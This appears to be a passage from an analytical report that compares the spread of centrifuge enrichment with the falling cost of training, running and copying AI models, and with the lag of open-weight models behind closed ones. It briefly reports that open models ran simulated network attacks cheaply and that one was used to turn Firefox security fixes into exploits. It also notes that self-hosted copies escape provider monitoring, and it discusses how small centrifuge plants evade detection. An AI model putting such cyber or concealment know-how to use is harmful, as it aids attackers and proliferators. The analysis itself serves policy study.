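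In his MIT lecture, Kemp said that countries had taken about 24 months on average to develop a centrifuge good enough for a bomb plant, starting from nothing. Australia was the slowest. It never had more than six people on the work, none with experience in the field, but it still had a working machine after about six years. Kemp compared the task to three or four doctoral dissertations.

The 24 months cover only the development of the machine. The country must then build a plant, which the 1964 engineers thought would take a strong industrial country 2.6 years and a weak one 4.8 years with the machines then available. They allowed more time for countries without access to the details of an existing design.

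The count of 13 in 20 is weaker evidence about poor countries than it seems. Italy and Sweden, which Kemp discussed in MIT News' *3 Questions*, had strong industries and never built a bomb. Several of the countries that worried Washington most had outside help. Pakistan began its weapons programme in about 1972 and relied partly on centrifuge technology stolen from Urenco, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Pakistan in turn helped Iran. The National Security Archive says both cases support early Union Carbide work, which found that an underdeveloped country could build a secret plant but would need outside help to do it quickly.

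In 1993, two years after the Gulf War, Iraq's obstacle to building a bomb was still the material. The CIA told Congress that year that Iraq probably still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians, according to exportcontrols.info, a website on export controls. The agency thought Iraq would need five to seven years to produce enough material for a bomb if sanctions and inspections ended, but might need less than one if it obtained the material illicitly from abroad.

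Kemp attributes such cases to organisation. He told MIT News that a state must know how to run a research programme, and that Libya, and possibly Iraq, seem to have failed because of their own politics and bureaucracy. Libya bought equipment abroad but lacked the ability to make the parts work together, and the equipment ended up at Oak Ridge after Libya gave up its programme.

Centrifuges are also hard to keep running. In his lecture, Kemp said that Japan built a large plant and almost all of its machines eventually broke because its engineers kept repeating an undetected mistake. He said Brazil was in the same position. Both countries have capable engineers and declared programmes, so they don't need to hide their purchases. These failures count less against Kemp's argument because a bomb plant doesn't have to last as long as a commercial one.

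Export controls also make a bomb harder to build. According to Asterisk, the controls that followed India's 1974 test increased the expense, time and risk. Kemp partly agrees. Jenkins describes him as holding that controls force a country to develop centrifuges itself and spend time on faults a supplier could have explained, and can keep it from building high-performance machines. Jenkins calls such controls a hurdle rather than a barrier.

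### Whether a small plant can stay hidden

The sharpest disagreement is over whether a country could build a bomb in secret. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that for much of the period since the Cold War a country had little chance of doing so, because fissile material was hard to get and large nuclear plants were easy to see. They write that enrichment and reprocessing either produce detectable emissions or need large infrastructure.

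Kemp disputes this for centrifuges. The gas inside them is below atmospheric pressure, so a leak lets air in and almost no uranium out. A centrifuge plant also uses so little power that its heat does not stand out in satellite images. According to Iran Watch, 3,000 centrifuges need about 32,000 square feet of floor space, roughly that of a large supermarket. Iran secretly built its Fordow plant for about that many, and the plant became public only in 2009.

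Kemp also describes long delays before centrifuge programmes were detected or disclosed. By his account, US intelligence did not officially conclude that the Soviet Union had centrifuges until 34 years after it built its first plant. China's programme escaped notice for about 21 years and Libya's for 16. North Korea began work around 1984 and revealed it 26 years later.

But none of these countries made its first bomb with a hidden centrifuge plant. The Soviet Union and China were already enriching uranium by diffusion, and the Soviet Union had tested a bomb years before its first centrifuge plant ran. North Korea's first bomb used plutonium. Libya and Iraq never finished their programmes. Allison and Herzog cite Iraq's as an example of a large secret programme that inspectors missed until 1991. A country that succeeded in secret would not appear on any list, though Kemp says the intelligence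 community is confident that no such country exists.

Kemp appears to be right about the physical signs of a small plant, and Allison and Herzog about the results. Governments found most of the programmes through people. Kemp says Washington learned of Iran's programme in about 1991 by watching people involved in it and in Pakistan's, though the wider world did not learn of it until 2002. He expects secrets to come out through tapped phones rather than sensors. Cheaper machines therefore make a programme easier to hide only if they also reduce the number of people who know about it.

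Allison and Herzog worry that this is about to change. 3D printers can make centrifuge rotors from special steel, and computer-controlled machine tools can shape other weapon parts. Large language models may supply some of the practical knowledge that once required experienced staff. These tools improve because ordinary businesses buy them, whereas centrifuges have no mass market. Detection, by contrast, has tended to improve in bursts after crises, as when the discovery of Iraq's programme led to stronger inspections.

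The model of the race between detection and concealment gives detection a starting score of 50 and concealment a score of 20, then lets the two grow at different rates. The scores are based on a reading of expert opinion, and the model is meant for comparing policies, not forecasting. It shows how a lead in detection could disappear if concealment tools improve quickly, but not whether they will.

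According to Iran Watch, inspectors have been unable to monitor Iran's centrifuge production since early 2021. If Iran made 10% more centrifuges than it installed at its declared sites up to May 2025, it would have had more than 1,300 advanced machines to spare.

A government that is caught pays far more than the price of the plant. In his MIT lecture, Kemp roughly estimated that sanctions on Iran since 1995 have cost $360 billion in 2025 dollars, mostly in lost exports, foreign investment and oil swaps. Other countries bore some of that loss, but even if Iran bore only a tenth, the sanctions cost it more than a thousand times as much as Kemp's centrifuge plant.

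## Why training a model of fixed ability gets cheaper

Enriching uranium has become cheaper only because each separative work unit (SWU) costs less to supply. Training an AI model of fixed ability gets cheaper both because each operation costs less and because fewer operations are needed, and the two savings multiply.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, put the relationship into symbols:

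compute = f_h(dollars)

performance = f_a(compute)

performance = f_a(f_h(dollars))

The function f_h, hardware price-performance, converts money into operations. The function f_a, algorithmic efficiency, converts operations into performance, such as accuracy on a test, provided the developer has enough training data. Both improve over time, so each year the same money buys a better model and the same performance costs less. Pilz and colleagues call these the performance effect and the access effect. Because the performance effect also helps the biggest spenders, Pilz and colleagues expect those spenders to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, while the access effect brings each capability within reach of smaller actors later.

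The same formula can be solved for the cost of a fixed capability. If each year chips deliver h times as many operations per dollar and the number of operations needed falls by a factor of s, the cost falls by a factor of g = h × s per year. With h = 1.5 and s = 3, matching a model that cost $100 million costs about $22 million a year later and about $5 million after two years.

Actual training costs have fallen at roughly that pace. Training a program to label photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall by a factor of nearly four each year. OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of rented computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic matched its performance for a tenth of the price.

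### What a dollar of chips buys

According to *Trends in AI* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, so it doubles every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *chip performance per dollar* calculates this by adding up the peak computing power of the AI chips sold in each quarter, covering 24 kinds of chip, and dividing it by what buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars. The 90% confidence interval for the yearly rate is 1.36 to 1.66.

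Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But the pace has been fairly steady over a longer period. Pilz and colleagues report that the price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, multiplying by about 1.4 each year.

An outsider may not get the average price. Google and Amazon design their own chips, and Epoch priced these at what the companies pay their manufacturers. On that basis, Google's TPU v6e gives 2.5 times as many operations per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but a small developer cannot buy on those terms. Export rules can also make computation more expensive. The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, gave about a seventh as many operations per dollar as the GB300. Epoch also leaves out the cost of the server around the chip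 and uses the speeds on specification sheets, which real training runs do not reach.

### How researchers estimate software progress

Software progress is harder to measure. A researcher needs to know how much compute went into each model, how capable the model is and when it came out. Developers often keep the amount of compute secret, and most tests stop being useful within a few years or even months because the best models score near the maximum.

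The figure that people quote most often describes the years up to 2023. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each one predicted the next word in standard collections of text. They started from a scaling law, a formula for how the prediction error L falls as a model gets more parameters, N, and more training text, D:

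L = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. The researchers assumed that better methods make each parameter and each word of text count for more by a fixed percentage every year, and estimated the percentages that best fit the record. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so the two percentages combine into a single rate for compute. The compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

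That is a fall by a factor of about 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a matching range, a factor of 2 to 6 a year, citing a 2024 study.

The estimate covers only pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text. It excludes post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason through a problem before answering, which have produced many of the gains since 2023. The method also assumes that all developers had equally good software at any given date, which Anson Ho, the lead researcher, concedes is false. Ho (2026), in Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* newsletter, reports Parker Whitfill's argument that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

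Because AI tests are short-lived, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. They gave each model an ability and each test a difficulty, and predicted the score from the gap between them, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. To estimate software progress, they measured how much ability rises with compute within a single family of models, such as Meta's Llama, and attributed the rest of the improvement to software. Their central estimate was that software progress cuts the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 6 each year, with intervals from 2 to 50 depending on the family. Another way of fitting the same data gave a factor of 20.

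### Drawing a line through the cheapest models

A more direct method needs no scaling law. The researcher picks a test score, lists in order of release every model that reaches it, and keeps only those that used less training compute than any earlier model on the list. The researcher then plots their compute against their release dates, on a scale where each step up is a tenfold increase, and draws the best-fitting straight line. The slope of the line gives the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that score.

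In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for international limits on AI development, did this for models released between 2023 and 2025. Scher took the compute figures from Epoch and the scores from an index that averages ten widely used tests. Each score level has its own line. The median line fell by a factor of 16 a year, while an average that gives more weight to the lines Scher trusted most fell by a factor of about 60.

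Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba are an example of such a fall. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train and did better on tests. At that pace, the compute needed would fall 40-fold in a year.

But no line has more than eight models on it, so one unusual model can change its slope a lot. At an index score of 45, Scher's line fell by a factor of 30,000 a year. At a score of 50, only two models qualified, and the line fell by a factor of about 2 a year.

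Release dates can also distort the estimates. Ho points out that OpenAI's GPT-5 matched xAI's Grok 4 about a month after Grok 4 came out, with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million, over a year. More likely, xAI used compute freely to reach that level early, which made the trend's starting point too high. Scher checked for this by removing two compute-heavy models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B. The weighted average dropped from 57 to 44, but the median stayed at 16, so the median is more reliable.

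The measured rate of decline also depends on the score chosen. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, applied the method to image recognition and found that the compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months. For 88% accuracy, close to the best result of the time, it halved every 20 days, a rate that would reduce it more than 200,000-fold in a year.

Ho's best guess from the published estimates is that the compute needed to train a model of fixed ability falls by a factor of 10 each year, counting post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but doubts that several methods with different flaws would all point to a fast fall by coincidence. In one check, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as the company's older GPT-3 but scored far better on a broad exam-style test, which implies a factor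 of 2 to 5 each year.

| Estimate | Evidence | Yearly fall in compute | Yearly fall in cost, with chips improving 1.49 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 231 models, 2012–2023, pre-training only | about 3 | about 4.5 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 179 models on one scale of ability | 6 | 9 |
| Ho | Judgement after reviewing the estimates | 10 (2–50) | 15 (3–75) |
| Scher | Lines through the cheapest models, 2023–2025 | 16–60 | 24–89 |

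The last column is calculated as if the hardware and software savings did not overlap, but they partly do. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, gives the example of a new chip that works faster with less precise numbers, a feature engineers can use only after reworking the training method. The company may then count the saving as better software, although the chip's specification already includes it as better hardware. Byrnes suspects that such double counting explains part of a 2025 guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

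Cheaper chips help an actor short of money, but only software progress weakens a legal limit set as a number of operations.

The disagreement has not narrowed much. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, uses a range of 3 to 60 times a year. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still found that estimates from different sources differed by a factor of ten.

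### Getting there first and catching up

Scher distinguishes two rates that people often lump together as "progress." Progress at the frontier is how much better a model the leading developers could build next year with the same compute. Catching up is how much less compute a follower needs to match a level of ability that another developer has already reached.

Nobody can observe the frontier rate directly, because no developer in 2012 spent a 2023 budget on 2012 methods. Researchers instead train small models with old methods and extrapolate. They can observe the rate of catching up in the record of released models.

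The relevant rate for a compute limit is how fast followers catch up, because the control window ends when a follower reaches the capability, however far ahead the leaders are by then.

Followers know that the goal is reachable, can often read how the leaders got there, and can use a leader's model to write training material for their own. Countries that pursued the bomb later also knew it could be built, but they still had to obtain their own fissile material.

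### How much of the gain comes from data

Ho finds it hard to believe that better algorithms alone explain these rates. OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If the compute needed for a given ability fell tenfold each year, it would have fallen a millionfold between them, yet their designs are not very different.

Better training data may account for much of the gap. Millidge (2025) argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, based on experience in the field, without measurements. Alibaba's Qwen3 has practically the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better, and Millidge credits almost all of the difference to data. Early models learned from barely filtered web pages. Developers now pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers, and generate huge amounts of maths and code aimed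 at the skills that tests measure.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran the experiment that Millidge had suggested. They took a published model design and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models with different combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per run. Over the whole period, better text cut the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, and better designs cut it 3.7-fold. They think the design changes matter more than this comparison suggests, because many of them made very large training runs possible. They also suspect that clean text helps small models most, since large models can learn from messy text too.

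Whether this slows down a small actor depends on who owns the data. Anyone can download the collections that Patel and Han used, so improvements in public data reach everyone. But Ho notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, and companies have little reason to share the expert-written data they buy. For an outsider without that data, the compute needed to match a model will probably fall more slowly than estimates based on the leading companies' models imply. None of the estimates includes spending on data, so the full cost of matching a model falls more slowly than the compute needed.

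Distillation gives the outsider a way around part of this problem. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of BERT, the larger model it learned from, and took 3% of the compute used to train BERT. Researchers usually count only the small model's compute, so they count the saving as software progress. This understates the effort the field as a whole needs, but a follower does not have to train the larger model.

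Distillation does not let a developer surpass the best existing models on the same budget, but that limit hardly matters to someone who only wants to match a known capability. If much of the gain comes from distillation, this weakens the case that progress at the frontier is fast, but not the case that followers can catch up quickly, as long as they can query the leader's model.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

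Some new methods save a much larger share of compute in large training runs than in small ones. Researchers call these gains scale-dependent. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that such gains account for most of the measured software progress.

One study compared the LSTM, the kind of network that most language models used before 2017, with the Transformer, which replaced it and is still used today. It trained both at a range of small sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a fairly easy level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the two curves to about 10²² operations, the size of a typical notable model from 2023, gave an estimated ratio of 352.

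A steady yearly rate of measured software progress therefore doesn't have to come from a steady supply of new methods. If developers had adopted the Transformer in 2018 and then invented nothing else, its lead over the LSTM would still have grown as training runs grew, and a researcher measuring against the LSTM would have recorded software progress every year. Gundlach and colleagues show that one recent series of models appears to gain 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but only a one-off doubling, with no growth after that, when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

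In total they account for a 3,360-fold saving between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1 times a year. The paper's first version gave 2.23 times a year, the figure Ho quotes. On a logarithmic scale, two changes make up 88% of the total: the switch to the Transformer, and a 2022 correction to the balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. At the smallest scale, everything they tested or took from other research comes to less than a 100-fold saving. For runs of 10¹⁶ operations, they think it could be only 20-fold, less than the improvement in chips over ten years.

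Patel and Han's experiments, which used different tests, support the same conclusion. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data and better designs together cut the compute needed by a factor of only 1.57 a year.

Tillman (2026) argues in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* that a cap on the size of training runs would hold for longer than expected by people who assume the compute needed for a given result falls threefold each year. If training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations from 2017 to 2025, that compute would have halved about every 13 months instead of every 7, and nearly all of the reduction would have come from the switch to the Transformer.

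Of all the objections, this one implies the slowest fall in compute for a small actor. As better methods reduce the compute needed for a fixed capability, the follower trains at smaller and smaller scales, where the next scale-dependent method saves less, so the yearly fall should shrink too. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues similarly warned in 2024 that their work offered no compelling evidence that anyone could train extremely small models to match much larger ones.

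The evidence for scale-dependence is thin, though. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight older chips. Their largest runs used about 10¹⁸ operations, or 10¹⁷ for the LSTM, and Ho objects that the first version of the paper projected the results to 10²³, at least 100,000 times as many. Over that range, a small error in the slope causes a large error in the projection. When they changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, the total saving ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The experiments also left out post-training. Ho adds that models improved a great deal in the year before the article without much growth in training compute, and better data explains this more easily than scale does.

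The slow rates from the small experiments probably do not apply to a well-funded company one or two years behind the leaders, but they may apply to an amateur with a few rented chips. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations. An actor with a thousandth of that compute still has 10²³, which is 100,000 times the largest run in the Gundlach experiments and 10,000 times the largest by Patel and Han. Nobody has published a controlled experiment at that size, but Scher's data include models in that range, such as Alibaba's, and there the compute needed fell quickly.

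Scale-dependence also affects whether training costs will keep falling. Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on compute to slow the discovery of new methods, because small runs don't reveal the benefits of methods that only help in large ones. Automation could speed up discovery if AI systems take over the research. Tadepalli modelled this with the supply of chips and human researchers held constant, and progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. The rate of efficiency progress was by far the largest source of uncertainty in that result.

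But better algorithms might be of little use to people without the compute to exploit them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a new algorithm adds nothing until training runs are large enough for it. In that case, even a burst of automated research would not make models from small training runs much more capable.

### Models that train for the test

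Every estimate for recent years relies on test scores, and developers can prepare their models for the tests. If a small new model matches an older large one on published exams but does worse on everything else, the cost of reproducing the older model's full ability has not fallen as far as the scores suggest. Ho thinks this should make people only slightly more sceptical of the fast estimates, because models carry some of what they learn over to other tasks.

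The problem affects large and small developers alike, but it could matter more for a small actor who wants an ability that no popular test measures. That actor cannot rely on years of other people's work on training data for it, so its cost may fall much more slowly than the cost of a good exam score.

Scores can also rise because a model reasons for longer before answering. Ho cites an estimate that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step, gained about as much on science and maths tests as they would have from ten times the training compute. These models also use more compute on each answer, so part of the money saved on training is spent on running them.

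### A fall at the small end

Comparing what GPT-2 cost to train with what it costs to match today avoids most of the extrapolation. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in early 2019 for about $43,000. A model trained with nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after three hours of training on eight rented chips, for $73. The cost fell by a factor of nearly 600 in seven years, or 2.5 per year.

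Byrnes roughly breaks down the saving by source. Cheaper hardware might explain a factor of 6, better public data a factor of 8, better learning algorithms a factor of 5 and faster code a factor of 2.5. The last three, the software share, multiply to a factor of 100, or about 1.9 times a year, close to the rate Tillman calculated for small runs.

Nanochat is a favorable example because its training text consists of educational web pages, which suit a test of knowledge, and because GPT-2 was a weak model even by the standards of 2020. But Karpathy got this result with public data and a budget that almost anyone could afford. If the cost of training GPT-2 had fallen by 5% a year, the rate that estimates suggest for a small centrifuge plant, it would still be about $30,000 today.

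## What it costs to run or copy a finished model

Karpathy spent $73 to train a model about as good as one from 2019. An actor who wants a more recent capability can often skip training, because another developer has already paid for it. Many developers sell answers from their models, and some publish the weights for anyone to download. If neither option is cheap enough, the actor can train a small model on a larger one's answers.

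### The price of an answer

Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, a piece of text that averages a little less than a word. Epoch AI found that the token price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. For other levels of performance, the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. The cost per question may have fallen more slowly, because newer models often reason at length before answering and so use many more tokens.

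Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, avoided this problem by pricing a whole test. They multiplied the tokens each model used on the test by the cheapest price that any seller charged, taking the prices from archived web pages from April 2024 to October 2025. Their largest sample was for GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, with 138 prices for 93 models. They then fitted this equation:

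log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · ln(score / (1 − score)) + β₂ · t

The score is the share of questions answered correctly, t is time, and β₂ is the rate at which the price of a given score falls. They kept only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, since a buyer would have no reason to choose the others. On science and maths tests, the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. With all the models included, it fell about half as fast. They had only 19 models for a software engineering test, too few to show that there was any progress.

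A falling price can reflect better chips, better algorithms or sellers cutting their profits. To separate these, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models. Any company with chips can run them and sell the answers, so competition should keep the price close to the cost of the computing. The researchers then divided the fall in price by the fall in hardware cost to estimate the contribution of better algorithms, which was about 3-fold a year.

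The price of open-weight models matters more for an actor whom the leading companies would refuse to serve, and it fell slightly more slowly than the price of closed models. For mid-range scores on the science test, the price of closed models dropped suddenly while the price of open ones did not, which suggests that closed sellers had been charging more than their costs.

The rate of decline also varied with the level of ability. The price of the highest scores on the science test fell 31-fold a year, while the price of the lowest scores fell 1.7-fold a year. A newly reached capability may therefore become cheaper very quickly at first and then more slowly, though 18 months is too short a period to show that the same capability goes through both phases.

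Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that a later study by David Roodman and Luke Emberson found a faster decline. The cost of a fixed level of performance fell about 47% a quarter over three years, or 13-fold a year. That was four times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing fell. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), the study used difficult tests, where Gundlach and colleagues also found the fastest declines.

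The best models are still not cheap to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a whole test had stayed flat or risen since 2024, because each new generation of models was larger and reasoned for longer. Some models cost thousands of dollars to run through the software test.

### Whether heavy use stays expensive

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks this cost could be a lasting burden. Developers now improve models partly by reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts at a task. Ord argues that this training helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, so getting the benefit requires paying for those outputs. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but has to pay for each answer separately.

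Ord also thinks reinforcement learning is a poor substitute for longer reasoning. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published charts of scores on a maths competition. Using 100 times as much computing per answer raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as far. Matching the first gain through reinforcement learning would take another 100-fold increase, or 10,000-fold in total.

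Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that new capabilities are expensive to use at first but do not stay expensive. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard maths problems. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 on a low setting needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI puts the general trend very roughly at 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

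The cost is falling for several reasons at once. Developers train models to reason more concisely and train smaller models to do what larger ones did, engineers find ways to produce each token with less computing, and chips improve. Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts and has probably improved its methods since.

The two sides are mostly describing different costs. Ord is concerned with the cost of running the best model at each date, which has stayed high. A limit on compute is meant to keep a particular capability away from people, so the relevant cost is that of running a model with that capability, which falls. Ord's point still matters for the first year or so after a capability appears, when a government can pay for it immediately but an amateur may be unable to afford it.

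Epoch AI gives two reasons why the fall in cost might slow. Models below some unknown size probably cannot handle long, varied tasks, however well they are trained. Small models trained to imitate large ones also tend to be brittle, and they do better on published tests than elsewhere, so part of the measured fall may not be real.

For some worrying skills, the cost of running a model is already small. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network that a model has to attack in 32 steps, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an attempt using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The last two are open-weight models from Chinese companies. V4-Pro got less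 far in the attack than the others.

Harder jobs cost more. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers used Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 per attack. If that cost fell 5- to 10-fold a year, it would be $100 to $200 by late 2027.

### The hardware a private copy needs

Someone who wants to avoid a seller's monitoring has to run a model on their own or rented hardware. The first constraint is the model's size, because a chip runs a model well only if the weights fit in its memory. At one byte per parameter, a 30-billion-parameter model takes up 30 gigabytes. Storing each parameter in half a byte halves the size but loses some quality.

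In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best models of any size with models that fit on a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a top gaming graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory that cost less than $2,500. The models that ran on the card matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, an Alibaba model with 31 billion parameters scored 53 on a general index of ability in July 2025, one point more than OpenAI's o1 had scored the previous December, but it scored four points lower than o1 on the GPQA-Diamond science questions.

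Small models have improved greatly on some tests. In 2023, GPT-4, which Epoch AI lists at 1.8 trillion parameters, correctly answered 31% of the questions on GPQA-Diamond, a science test. Two years later Hunyuan-4B, a model of about 4 billion parameters from the Chinese company Tencent, answered 61%. But on MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge, Hunyuan-4B scored only 52%, while another small model that also got 61% on GPQA-Diamond scored 74%. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models than large ones for particular tests, so small models probably lag by more than 6 to 12 months in ordinary use.

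The best open-weight models are now far too large to fit on a gaming card. According to Epoch AI, Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters. Amazon's Ergo, released in December 2026, has 1.1 trillion. At one byte per parameter, the weights of either model take up about a terabyte, too much to fit on 30 gaming cards combined.

The models a gaming card can run may therefore have fallen further behind the frontier since 2025. Ahmad Osman forecasts that a single 32-gigabyte card will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027, according to a summary of his talk (AI Engineer, 2026). He calls this forecast conservative, and expects the model to be a newer, more efficient one because GLM-5.2 itself is too large for the card. GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025, so the card's model would be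 about two years behind the frontier instead of 6 to 12 months.

But a terabyte is a modest amount for a data centre. Eight of Nvidia's H100 chips have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, enough for a trillion parameters stored at half a byte each. Renting them costs about $24 an hour at Karpathy's rate. Training takes far longer, though. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2 took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which would take the same eight chips 12 years at about 10¹⁵ operations a second each.

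Users don't have to manage chips themselves, because hosting companies run open-weight models for customers. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what customers put through OpenAI's own developer interface at the end of March 2026. A host can monitor its customers and refuse some of them, so using one is less private than renting bare chips.

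Chips still limit how many copies an actor can run. Stewart reports an estimate by Epoch AI's Jason Li that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million copies of a frontier model at once, or almost 2 billion copies of a cheaper one. Eight chips are enough for someone who needs one copy to work through a problem, but not for a government that wants the equivalent of a million extra engineers. Chip controls can therefore limit large-scale use of a capability long after they stop limiting access to it.

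### How long before a free copy appears

Downloading a terabyte of published weights over a one-gigabit connection takes a little over two hours. After that, AISI notes, the developer cannot recall the copy, monitor or ban its users, or fix a weak safeguard in it.

The open-weight lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open model that matches it. Epoch AI has measured this lag with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. It compared the dates when closed and open models first reached each score, treating statistically indistinguishable scores as equal. In October 2025 it found an average lag of 3.5 months since January 2023 (usually rounded to 3), with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Open models sometimes caught up with the best closed model, as Meta's Llama 3.1-405B briefly did in 2024.

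In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of 4 months since the start of that year. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When the open model's score had to be higher than the closed model's, the lag was 6 months.

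AISI tested models' hacking skills on 70 separate tasks, such as finding weaknesses in software, with five attempts at each, and on simulated networks. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the separate tasks and one from almost seven months earlier on the networks. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released from January to September 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), similarly found that the model's cyber skills were like those of a closed model released four months earlier, and its general abilities like those of one released six months earlier.

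By October 2026, GLM-5.3 was the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that it scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), which puts it 6 to 7 months behind. They caution that some of the scores depend on only a few tests.

*How far behind are open models?* gives the longest lag. It divides each of 17 tests into score levels, usually five percentage points apart. The lag at each level is the number of months between the first closed model to reach it and the first open one. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several levels in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 passed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. In 2026, the lag was 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions.

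*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the most recent figures, based on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model in early December 2026, was 64 days behind the closed frontier when Moonshot released its weights in November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind.

| Source | Date | Skill | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
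| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General and cyber | 6 months general, 4 months cyber |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | 17 varied tests | 4–6 months public, 8–10 months private |
| Mantell and Stewart | October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
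| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 2 months for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 6 for Ergo, at release |

### Why the measured lags differ

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from the choice of tests. Developers who publish their weights seem to train for public tests more than closed developers do, which would explain why the lag nearly doubles when the questions are private. Epoch AI says its own estimate of 4 months may be too low for the same reason.

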